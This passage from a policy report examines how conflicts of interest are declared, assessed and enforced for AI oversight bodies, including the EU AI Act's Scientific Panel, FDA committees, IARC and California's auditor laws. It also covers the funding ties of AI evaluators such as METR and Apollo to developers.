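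That calculation adds holdings together, which the Scientific Panel's form does not. On the same reasoning, Ruth's 27,000 euros would look minor if she had 600,000 euros invested (4.5 per cent) and serious if she had 100,000 (27 per cent). Comparing a stake with a member's wealth is a sensible way to measure temptation, but it lets richer members keep larger stakes, which the public may find hard to accept.

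The FDA must publish each financial waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, along with the reasons for it and the type, nature and size of the interest. FDA guidance provides a standard format. The agency does not publish appearance authorizations because, according to FDA officials, federal ethics regulations generally prohibit it.

The difference matters because authorizations can outnumber waivers. The GAO reviewed 17 meetings of the FDA's two committees on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. The 496 invitations to members led to 15 recusals, seven appearance authorizations and one waiver, so the public could read the reasons for only one of the eight exceptions. Waivers were more common in some other fields. The committee on cancer drugs received 24 between June 2018 and September 2024, though nine of the drug centre's committees received none.

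The FDA's method for deciding these cases is also less public than it was. It used to publish a ten-step procedure for assessing financial conflicts but withdrew it in 2019 to update it. As of March 2026 it had drafted a replacement but not published it. The GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and explain its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed.

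In an August 2026 complaint, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), an American watchdog group, claimed that seven members of an FDA committee had financial ties to the peptide and pharmaceutical industries when the committee met. It asked the health department's inspector general to investigate whether they had broken the law by taking part without waivers. These are allegations, and a tie to an industry is not always a conflict under the law. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the FDA overlooked such ties, judged them irrelevant or issued authorizations that it could not publish.

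The Scientific Panel's rules contain no comparable waiver for a provider's employees and contractors, so the panel can hear them only as outsiders.

### Invited specialists at IARC

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether chemicals, occupations and other exposures can cause cancer. Under the preamble to its reports, as amended in January 2019, IARC gives experts with a conflict of interest a smaller role instead of waiving the conflict (IARC, 2019).

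When the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) evaluates a substance, it may include an "invited specialist", who has critical knowledge and experience but also a conflict of interest serious enough to keep her from developing or influencing the evaluation. She can join the discussions and help draft the section on how people are exposed to the substance. She cannot write up or interpret the cancer data, take part in the evaluation, or chair the meeting. IARC invites such specialists only when necessary and in limited numbers.

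An AI review panel could divide its work similarly. An engineer with ties to a developer could describe how the developer's containment system works, and members without ties could decide whether it was adequate. The two roles would be harder to separate than in cancer research, because the engineer could favour the company in the description itself, for example by treating a known weakness as a rare fault. Someone without ties should check the description against the logs.

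A weakness of the arrangement is that specialists take part in the discussion, and one who knows something nobody else in the room knows may well persuade the people who decide. IARC reduces the risk by publishing all participants' names and a summary of their interests about two months before the meeting, so that others can report undeclared ties. All participants update their declarations when the meeting opens.

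When a scientist without conflicts has published a study on the substance under review, IARC also requires people not associated with the study to write or review its summary and to lead the discussion of it. A standards body could apply the same rule to a member's own benchmark when recusing that member would remove too much expertise.

The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical companies, objected in 2019 that IARC reduces experts from outside academia and research institutes to observers. It attributed this to a belief that such people inherently have conflicts of interest. IARC says observers may speak only when the chair invites them to, so their role is small. But the written rule refers to conflicts of interest, not type of employer. A chemist whose company makes the substance under review plainly has a conflict, while one from an unrelated company may not, so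 officials should assess them separately.

Under IARC's approach, an expert with a conflict of interest can join the discussion but not vote. A waiver lets her vote too. A panel that lacks knowledge can usually get what it needs from the discussion. It needs a waiver only if excluding conflicted members would leave too few people to decide.

### Australia's register of conflicts

Officials should also record why they reached a decision. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which assessed technology for checking people's ages, published a register that lists the person's name, their role, the details of the conflict and the action taken for each declared conflict. Team members had until 31 January 2025 to submit their first entries, and an ethics committee reviewed them before publication.

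The clearest entries, for the person who led the trial's work with outside organisations, show what each interest was, which tasks it affected and what he could no longer do. He was executive director of a trade association whose members were likely to have their products tested, so the trial restricted him to outreach and excluded him from testing any system. He was also secretary general of another organisation that might submit a product, and the trial kept him out of that submission too.

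The entry for the project director is weaker. He declared a tie to ACCS, which tests and certifies products for age assurance companies. In response, the register cites ACCS's public client list, its governance rules, and the fact that the trial was open to companies that were not clients. This eases the concern that clients had an advantage in getting into the trial, but it does not settle whether he would help judge their products' performance.

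Another team leader ran a consultancy with several ties to the industry, including workshops for a company that sells age checks. On 3 February the ethics committee, without him and one other person, agreed that this might be an apparent conflict but was not an actual one, and took no action. The entry records who decided and when, but not why. That finding would not be enough at the Scientific Panel, because the Commission's definition includes conflicts that people may reasonably perceive. Officials would still have to explain why it was unreasonable to perceive a conflict, or say what they would do about it.

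The trial's independent reviewer declared research funding from several sources, including Google's charitable arm. This was not considered a real conflict, again with no reason given. A reader would want to know whether Google stood to gain from the results. The action column is blank for the chair of the advisory board, who was involved with organisations that publicly support age assurance, so readers can't tell whether the committee cleared him or forgot to fill it in.

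The gaps are visible only because the trial published the register. The European Commission publishes the Scientific Panel members' biographies and declarations in a single file. But the implementing regulation's list of documents that the secretariat must publish does not include the assessments or any restrictions on members. A reader can therefore learn that a member answered "yes" on a declaration without learning what officials did about it.

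### Common errors

Vague entries are probably the easiest error to fix. "Consultancy for technology companies, 2022 to 2024" leaves out the clients' names, the subject of the work and the income from it. A better entry would be "Advised Company A on tests for cyberattack capability, March 2022 to June 2024, about 5 per cent of my income." The Scientific Panel's form has columns for the dates, the organisation and a description, but not for amounts. EFSA's form also covers earnings. In one declaration to EFSA (2026), an expert listed work on conferences and studies about food law and recorded its effect on annual earnings as 0 per cent.

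Applicants also leave out their employer's funding, often because they never see the contracts. A good entry identifies who funds the employer. IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) has such an entry for an observer who worked for a consulting firm. It discloses that the American Beverage Association had bought research from the firm and had paid for the observer's travel and the preparation of comments.

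Whole bodies can make the same mistake. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the United Nations' panel of 40 AI experts, which is separate from the EU's. The panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not given the amounts or conditions, or published its members' individual interests. Readers therefore could not judge how much the panel depended on any of its funders. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that the funders controlled the panel.

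The third error is deciding without recording the reasons. When EFSA (2024) assessed its management board, it wrote a short assessment and conclusion for each person. It found no conflict for one alternate member, but suggested that the board look again at his interests before discussing certain items, such as outsourcing programmes. This is more useful than a bare "no conflict" because it identifies when the answer might change.

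A written record need not be long. If Ines joined the panel on the milder version of her facts, hers might read:

Company A supplied 4 per cent of the member's employer's income in 2025, for testing models, but the member does not work on the contract. The interest affects any matter about Company A and any advice on which outside evaluators are acceptable. On 20 May 2026, the head of the secretariat decided to appoint the member on the condition that they receive no papers on these tasks and take no part in discussing, drafting or voting on them. The employer could lose income if the panel criticised Company A or recommended stricter requirements for evaluators, but the amount is too small to justify excluding the member from other work. The decision will be reviewed if the share of income passes 10 per cent or the member starts work on the contract.

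The 10 per cent figure is only an example. Officials should also ask whether Company A's rivals pay the same employer, since several small contracts could together leave Ines free to work on very little.

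## Monitoring members and enforcing the rule

An assessment of a member's interests starts to go out of date as soon as officials sign it. If Ines's employer took on a larger contract with Company A, officials would need to review her restrictions, but only she or her employer would know about the change. After members are appointed, the rule works only if they report such changes and officials act on them.

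### Keeping declarations up to date

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, members of the Scientific Panel must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. The form in the Commission's call for applications is more specific, and everyone who signs it promises to report any change promptly, "including as regards upcoming activities", and to fill in a new form.

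If a member signs a contract in March to start work at an AI developer in September, she must file a new form in March. She has probably also lost her eligibility then, because an employment contract is a contractual relationship with a provider even before work starts. A job offer she is still considering is less clear. The form has no question about offers, although its catch-all heading would cover one. Drafters should mention negotiations by name, because a person who hopes for a job has a reason to please the company.

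Neither the regulation nor the form sets a deadline in days for reporting changes or requires members to confirm periodically that nothing has changed. If officials hear nothing from a member for a year, they cannot tell whether her interests stayed the same or she forgot to report a change. IARC avoids this problem by having participants update their declarations when a meeting opens, and the Scientific Panel could do the same.

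The duty ends with the member's term. The regulation sets no cooling-off period, so a member could start work at a developer the day after she leaves. She would still have to keep the panel's secrets, but that wouldn't stop her from being lenient toward a future employer in her last few months on the panel.

### Checking conflicts before each task

The regulation gives the panel's secretariat a general duty to identify and manage conflicts but does not specify how. The most concrete check comes when the Commission, after consulting the chair, appoints a rapporteur and two contributors for a task. It must consider possible conflicts and security concerns as well as expertise and availability. It must also consult members before appointing them, which gives them a chance to disclose a tie that officials have missed.

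That check may not happen when members act on their own initiative. They can start preparing a qualified alert at any time without being appointed, so officials have no fixed moment to ask about conflicts. If the AI Office acts on the alert, the secretariat appoints three members to advise on the measures, but the article on that step does not mention conflicts either. The secretariat's general duty covers both situations but is easy to overlook when work is urgent. The panel could address this by requiring each member who joins an alert to declare any relevant ties in writing before seeing a draft.

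Conflicts can also affect what the panel chooses to study. According to the European Commission, officials at the November meeting invited members to suggest topics for future work. A member whose employer sells tests for biological risks might sincerely suggest more work on those risks. No company is under review at that point, so a check against a list of companies would miss the tie.

Members can also have ties to the authority they advise. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. On 5 November 2026, the European Commission still listed him as a member of the panel. Nothing suggests that he has acted improperly, but Article 68, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, forbids members to take instructions from anyone. If he holds both roles,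 he might have to vote on an alert to the office where he is Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing a short note on how the roles fit together.

### The rules of procedure

The regulation leaves much of the detail to the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel adopts by simple majority with the secretariat's agreement. The rules must cover voting and put the principles on independence and confidentiality into practice, and the secretariat must publish them.

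By late November 2026, nearly six months after the appointments, the panel did not appear to have published its rules of procedure. The European Commission's page about the panel has members' biographies and declarations but no mention of such rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a recused member has to leave the room or still receives the papers, or how the panel counts her in a vote.

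New bodies need time to write such rules. The AI Act's Advisory Forum adopted its own on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By then the panel had already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a tie to either company would have mattered. The European Commission reported the questions but did not mention whether any member had recused themselves.

### How recusal affects a vote

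The European Commission's implementing regulation requires a majority "of the members of the scientific panel" for a qualified alert and a third of them for a document request. It does not mention recused members, but they are still members, so the natural reading is that they count in the total. With all 60 seats filled, the thresholds would then stay at 31 and 20 votes however many members recused themselves.

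The table compares that reading with one that counts only members who are free to vote.

| Members recused | Members free to vote | Alert, if all 60 count | Alert, if only free members count | Document request, if all 60 count | Document request, if only free members count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 31 (52%) | 31 | 20 (33%) | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 31 (62%) | 26 | 20 (40%) | 17 |
| 25 | 35 | 31 (89%) | 18 | 20 (57%) | 12 |
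| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 16 | 20 (67%) | 10 |

With 25 members recused, an alert could still pass if four of the other 35 were absent or voted against it, but not if five did. That many recusals are unlikely in a case about one company, but more plausible when the panel considers a question that affects every large developer.

A fixed threshold also means that recusing a member can help the company under review in the vote but cannot hurt it. If a member has ties to a rival and would have voted for the alert, recusing her removes a vote in favour. If a member has ties to the company under review and would have voted against the alert, recusing her keeps her out of the discussion but does not change the count, because the alert still needs 31 votes from other people.

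The panel probably cannot fix this in its rules of procedure. The regulation lets it add "more specific procedures" for alerts, but an alert still needs at least a majority of the members. If 18 members issued an alert because 25 others had withdrawn, the company could argue that the alert was invalid. The regulation's preamble supports the company, since it justifies the majority requirement by an alert's possible implications for a provider. The Commission could reply that the regulation has to be read in a way that lets the panel do its main job. A court might agree, but amending the regulation would be safer.

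If an alert failed, the Commission could still demand information from the company, but the panel would lose its formal power to make the AI Office consider the matter within two weeks.

### Publication and search engines

The European Commission publishes members' declarations but, according to its guidance to applicants, takes technical measures to tell search engines not to show them in results. The guidance gives no reason, but the likely one is to protect the privacy of relatives, who did not apply themselves. A declaration may describe a husband's job or a parent's shares, and without these measures, anyone who searched for the relative's name might find out about their connection to an AI company.

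The drawback is that a search for a member's name and a developer's name will not bring up the declaration. The reader has to know about the panel, find its page and open a file that covers all 60 members. A journalist investigating the panel will manage that, but a former colleague who remembers a contract the member left out may never see the declaration.

Other bodies make declarations easier to search. The European Medicines Agency keeps its experts' declarations in searchable databases, according to Tucker and colleagues. The Commission could let search engines list members' own interests while keeping relatives' details in a separate document.

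The Commission publishes a member's form only while that person is a member, and it keeps applicants' data only for the panel's term. Anyone checking in 2029 whether a former member had declared a tie to her new employer would need a saved copy. The regulation does not require the secretariat to keep earlier versions online after an update. If the secretariat replaced the old form with the new one, readers could not see what had changed or when.

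### Dismissal and replacement

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the AI Office "may take all appropriate measures", including dismissal, if a member breaks the rules on independence or declarations. The regulation also lets the Commission dismiss an expert who no longer meets the conditions for membership. Dismissal is not automatic in either case, even for a member who takes a job with a provider.

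It is sensible to give officials some discretion. A member who reports a small grant a month late should not lose her seat, and officials can instead warn her or take her off a task. But the AI Act requires members to be independent of providers, so officials should not have discretion to keep someone who works for one. A clearer rule would make dismissal automatic for members employed by a provider and let officials decide how to handle late or incomplete forms.

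The AI Office could also use its discretion against a member who has done nothing wrong. It helps run the secretariat, can dismiss members and decides what to do about their alerts. A member who keeps pressing it to act against a company might fear that it will look for faults in her paperwork as grounds to dismiss her. General EU law gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them, but the regulation sets out no procedure of its own. An official from outside the AI Office should decide cases against members and give written reasons.

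When the Commission dismisses a member, it appoints a replacement for the rest of the term from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat. If nobody on the list is suitable, it can issue a new call. Officials therefore have less excuse to keep a member with a conflict of interest, although replacing a small country's only expert may still be hard. Someone who joined the list in 2026 may have taken company money by 2027, so the secretariat should ask for a new declaration before the Commission appoints them.

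In its public accounts of the panel up to late November 2026, the European Commission does not mention dismissing or recusing any member for a conflict of interest. Its list of members still had 60 names on 5 November, so any member who had left by then had already been replaced. But the regulation does not require the secretariat to announce recusals, and a dismissal might show up only as a changed name on the list.

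### California's sanctions

California's new laws contain more specific sanctions, but they apply to auditing organisations and individual auditors rather than to members of a public panel.

| | Scientific Panel member | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When changes must be reported | Promptly, on a new form | Within 90 days, if a change materially affects the details on the register | In an annual report |
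| Who can act | The AI Office or the Commission | GovOps, with the accountancy board coordinating enforcement for accountants | GovOps |
| Main sanction | Any appropriate measure, up to dismissal | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of IVO status |

Under AB 1405, GovOps can investigate alleged violations. According to Mondaq, a confirmed violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Removal will not legally bar an auditor from working until registration becomes compulsory in 2029. If GovOps opens the register in December 2027 and removes an auditor a month later, the auditor could keep working for almost a year.

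The 90-day duty may also miss conflicts, because it applies to the details GovOps publishes about an auditor, such as its certifications and services. A loan from a client would break the independence rules if it could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, but the auditor would not clearly have to report it. GovOps might learn of the loan only from a complaint. It could then examine the auditor's reports and supporting documents, which auditors must keep for ten years.

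SB 813 requires GovOps to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. The enacted text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, lists six factors the procedures must take into account, including conflicts that impair independence, material misrepresentations in an application or audit report, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. The law does not specify how serious a conflict must be before GovOps suspends an IVO.

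An IVO that lost its status could apparently keep auditing as long as it stayed on the register. Its clients might not mind much, because in a lawsuit over harm, an audit is legally relevant if the auditor followed an identified standard, even if the auditor is not an IVO. The threat of losing the status will therefore matter only if customers or regulators come to value it.

IVOs must report annually to GovOps and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation, but their funding disclosures need to cover only changes. An IVO that got 80 per cent of its income from one developer when it applied, and still does, would have no change to report. GovOps could correct this by requiring every applicant to state each large client's share of its income and to report those shares again every year.

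The IVO can redact trade secrets from the report, and it might claim that a client's name is one. If it redacts anything, it must keep the full information for five years and describe and justify the redaction, so a reader would at least know that something was missing.

### The dispute over the UN panel

Outsiders sometimes notice what a body's own officials have missed or tolerated. In July 2026, for example, Tucker and colleagues criticized the UN's scientific panel on AI for not having published any individual declarations.

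Tucker and colleagues compared the UN panel with three other international bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual disclosure forms, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. A body can manage conflicts this way without publishing them, but the public then has to trust the committee. Tucker and colleagues thought the UN panel should publish itemised declarations because the panel had itself warned about the concentration of power in AI.

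The case for strict rules is weaker for the UN panel than for the EU's, because the UN panel assesses the state of the science and does not advise on action against named companies. But its choice of topics can influence governments. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They asked for an explanation of how the panel had ranked its topics, but did not question those members' integrity. Declarations of interest alone would not provide that explanation, since a scientist may study a risk because she thinks it is serious.

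They also pointed out that the UN panel had relied heavily on evidence from AI developers, such as benchmark scores, while warning that developers often assess their own systems. A company can influence a report this way even if no panel member has ties to the company. The panel could tell readers who produced each important result and whether anyone else had checked it.

Besides publication, Tucker and colleagues asked for a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and for pooled funding in place of earmarked national donations. They also wanted the panel's scientific work clearly separated from its secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy mandate. The EU's panel has a similar problem, since the AI Office helps run its secretariat. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the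 panel. It is unclear whether the UN panel has published individual declarations since July.

### The complaint about the code of practice consultants

Another dispute concerned outside contractors, whom rules for expert members often don't cover. In September 2024, the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary rules to help companies comply with the AI Act. The AI Office also hired Wavestone, a French consultancy, Intellera, an Italian one, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, to support the work. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused these contractors of having conflicts of interest. In June 2025, the groups took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. They said the Commission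 had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

A support contractor that summarises hundreds of comments for the experts who write the text can influence which objections they notice. A consultancy might also advise companies that will have to follow the code, or plan to sell help with complying. The Scientific Panel's declaration rules would not cover such ties, because they apply to individual members. A body that hires contractors should put its conflict-of-interest rule in their contracts and require them to name relevant clients.

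The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a finding on the complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three open inquiries about AI, which concern transparency in the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess EU funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the code of practice. The article does not link any of them to the consultants. The allegation remains unproven. The Commission published the finished code in July 2025, about five weeks after the complaint. Because the Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot overturn a decision, a finding would mainly have helped with the next code.

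The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment of the Commission's AI envoy, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. A Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner quoted there claims that the envoy owns millions of euros of shares in AI companies. Both groups oppose the appointment, and opening an inquiry does not establish wrongdoing. But if the claim is correct, officials should have dealt with the shares before appointing him, because he would have had to disclose them on a declaration form like the Scientific Panel's.

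### Signs that a rule exists only on paper

None of these signs is proof, but several together should worry anyone who relies on the body's advice:

- Nobody ever withdraws. On the FDA's opioid committees, about 3 per cent of invitations led to a recusal, which would be about two people at a full meeting of a 60-member panel. Strict entry rules should lower that number, but a panel with no recusals in two years should be able to explain why.
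- Declarations never change. Among 60 researchers, some will win a grant, change jobs or marry within two years.
- The body works on cases before it has published its recusal procedure, as the Scientific Panel appears to have done.
- Officials learn about members' ties from journalists.
- The same officials decide on conflicts and urgently need the expert's help.
- Complaints get no answer. A body that has looked into a tie and found it harmless can usually say so in a paragraph.

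A standards body can test its rule cheaply with spot checks. Each year, someone outside the secretariat could pick six of the 60 members at random and compare their declarations with their recent papers, company registers and their universities' lists of grants. The checks would miss private shareholdings and unwritten promises of work, but they might still make the other 54 members more careful, provided that members know about the checks in advance and cannot predict who will be picked.

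## Why independent AI safety experts often have ties to AI companies

A panel of AI safety experts would have many ties to AI companies, most of them formed through safety research itself. A researcher who wants to test a model before its release has to get it from the company that built it. The company will usually ask for a confidentiality agreement, and it may offer a fee or free computing power.

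The field is also small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with AI companies during their careers.

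### How ties arise

The most basic tie is early access to models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given early and near-final versions of its o3 model to outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The EU's bar on employees and contractors applies to a researcher with such access only if she has her own contract with the company. If her employer signed the agreement, she would declare the access as non-monetary support, and officials would decide what to do about it.

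Some evaluators also charge for testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The bar does not clearly apply to Apollo's employees, who are in the same position as Ines, the hypothetical applicant.

Free use of AI models can be as significant a tie to a company as a fee. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a large amount of free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said its work with unreleased models and its free use of products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". A conflict-of-interest rule that covered only jobs and fees would miss this tie, which METR considered worth disclosing.

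Fellowships and training programmes can pass on company support to people who have never dealt with the company. In March 2026, OpenAI gave MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex worth an estimated $120,000, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. If 100 trainees shared it equally, each would have received $1,200 worth. The EU's form covers fellowships and non-monetary support, so a trainee who later applied to the panel should mention it, but such a small sum would hardly justify rejecting her application.

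University grants work similarly, though the sums are usually larger. Article 10(2) does not apply to a professor whose university holds the grant agreement, but she has to declare the grant.

Shares kept by former employees are harder to document, because private companies seldom publish shareholder lists. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. The EU's rule covers shares only through the declaration form, which has a 10,000-euro threshold. A former employee whose shares have no market price may find it hard to tell whether she has passed it. Stock options raise a different problem because they usually come with a contract between the holder and the company. A former employee with unused options might fall under the bar on contractual relationships, while a colleague who had already turned hers into shares might not.

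Confidentiality can also make an expert less useful to a panel. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. If one of them sat on a review panel and had to leave a discussion, she might be unable to explain why without revealing that the model existed. If she had promised secrecy only to METR, the EU's bar would not apply to her, because METR is not a provider.

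Philanthropic money can also create a tie to AI companies if the donor owns shares in them. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That restriction does not mention shareholders who work elsewhere. METR's list of supporters includes foundations, pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but the list does not show whether any of them own shares in AI developers.

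Suppose a donor supplies a fifth of an evaluator's budget and has half her wealth in one AI developer's shares. Even if she never asks about a test result, the evaluator's staff could worry that a harsh report would hurt her finances. A rule about ties to providers would not cover this, because the donor is not a provider. Officials could ask evaluators' employees to name any donor who supplies more than a tenth of the budget, and ask those donors about large holdings in AI companies.

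Some ties are personal. METR disclosed in one of its reports that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close relationships with AI company employees. Most of these relationships would fit only under the final, catch-all heading on the EU's form.

### What METR and Apollo accept

METR and Apollo do similar work but have opposite policies on fees.

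| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for assessing a developer | Refuses them | Generally asks for the market rate, but refuses pay that depends on the result |
| Free tokens | Accepts them | Published norms do not mention them |
| Other company money | Refuses it | Refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Donations from company staff | Refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies | Published norms do not mention them |
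| Conflicted staff | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses anyone with a financial interest from that evaluation |

METR refuses fees to protect its independence and the public's trust in it. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has explained that part of its job is to judge developers' arguments about the safety of their models. These arguments increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained, so METR has to hire people who could otherwise work for the developers. It competes with the developers on pay, which an evaluator that charges no fees can do only if it has generous donors.

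Apollo wants evaluation to become an industry in which customers pay for the work, as they do in established industries. That would let an evaluator grow without depending on a few foundations. Apollo has also had philanthropic support; Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700. Apollo has since announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* that it is becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

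Unlike METR, Apollo has to hope that AI developers will hire it again. But METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models about as much as Apollo does, because developers can stop granting that access and donors can't buy it for METR.

That dependence has not kept METR from publishing harsh findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to the review, a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before, so in this case, at least, an evaluator did not lose access after criticizing a company. But readers see only the criticism that evaluators publish, so one blunt review cannot show how often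 evaluators soften their findings.

### Counting the ties of panel members

The European Commission publishes declarations from all 60 members of its Scientific Panel, but its page about the panel gives no total for ties to AI providers. The job categories on the page, such as academia and independent research, are too broad to replace a count, because a professor may have a company grant and an independent researcher may have no company funding.

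A count that other people could repeat would follow these steps:

1. Count an entry only if it names a provider of AI systems or models, or an organisation that a provider controls.
2. Record the kind of tie, such as a past job, consultancy, research support, shares or a relative's interest.
3. Separate the member's own ties from support that went to an employer or research group.
4. Separate current ties from those that have ended.
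5. Count each member once in the total, even if that member has several ties.

The fifth step can change the result considerably. In an invented example, if 12 members declared past jobs with providers, 15 declared research support and five declared both, the total would be 22 members rather than 27. One newspaper could therefore report 27 "ties" and another 22 "members with ties", and both would be correct.

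The third step matters because some members will have searched their employer's funding more widely than others, so a count that mixed personal and institutional ties would make the more careful members appear to have more conflicts of interest.

A declared tie would not be evidence of a breach either. A member who left a provider in 2023 would have to declare the job, but having held it would not break the rule. The count could also miss real ties, such as Ruth's small shareholding or the fees paid to Ines's employer.

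### Does strict exclusion lose the best experts?

On one side of the dispute, Zenner and Bloomfield expect good experts to have links to AI companies. If they are right, a panel that excludes everyone with such links will know less about the models than the companies it questions.

ICCL takes the other side, quoting David Michaels, the longest-serving head of the US workplace safety agency, as saying that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and has to be eliminated. It also quotes Kanter, a US assistant attorney general, who complained that it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" in many fields. ICCL uses Kanter's complaint as a warning about industry influence, but the complaint also supports Zenner's position, because a rule that admits only neutral experts would leave few to choose from.

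The Commission filled all 60 seats on the Scientific Panel, whose expertise includes testing models, cyberattacks and measuring computing power. This does not settle the matter, because the panel's rule is less strict about employers' ties than about personal ones. The rule allows people who run evaluation organisations to serve. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, can be a member because Apollo's testing contracts belong to Apollo rather than to him personally. A rule that also covered employers' contracts might have produced a very different panel.

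Strict exclusion can also be unfair to academics with little funding. A professor at a wealthy university can run her experiments on its computers, while a lecturer at a small one may need free credits from a developer to do similar work. A rule that counts credits would exclude only the lecturer, although she may be the more independent thinker. A rule that bars anyone whose employer takes fees would exclude Apollo's staff but admit METR's, because METR's donors can replace the fees.

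The unfairness to the lecturer is real, but she still depends on a developer that can cancel her credits. The body could offer her public computing before she joins, or at least keep her out of decisions about that developer. If it admitted her without doing either, it would treat her more fairly at the expense of fairness to a rival of the developer.

Those who favour exclusion can also reply that a panel can use experts' knowledge without giving them a vote. It can invite them as witnesses, or use the arrangements for non-voting specialists that IARC and the EU already have. This works well when the panel knows what it wants to ask, for example how a logging system records an agent's commands.

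Inviting experts with company ties only to explain technical matters works less well when their main skill is noticing questions nobody else has asked. METR doubted Anthropic's survey partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. If a panel had invited METR's staff only to explain how the model worked, it might never have heard about the survey's faults. A panel that excludes such experts from voting should let them read the public evidence in advance and suggest questions in writing.

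Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. If he is right, evaluators gain their expertise through the same relationships that make them dependent on the companies, so a panel that wants this expertise has to accept some of that dependence.

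The two sides are partly arguing about different people. The case for excluding someone is strongest when they currently earn money from a developer or hold its shares, since others can usually supply the same knowledge. It is much weaker for someone who tested a model two years ago under terms that let her publish what she found. If she were excluded, the panel would lose what she learned, and recusing her from decisions about her own tests would remove most of the conflict of interest.

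### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that month. At the end of the month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it did not settle who should choose or pay them. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, identified money as the problem, because evaluators need some way to support their work.

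The companies have so far chosen their own evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The table lists what is known about length and payment.

| Developer | Evaluator | Size or length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | METR's policy is to take no fee |
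| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Unclear, but Apollo normally charges |
| OpenAI | METR | A review of one large training run | METR's policy is to take no fee |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Unclear | Unclear |

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. NPR reports that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and that the companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. A harsh report could therefore hurt sales of tools that Accenture promotes. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued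 that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

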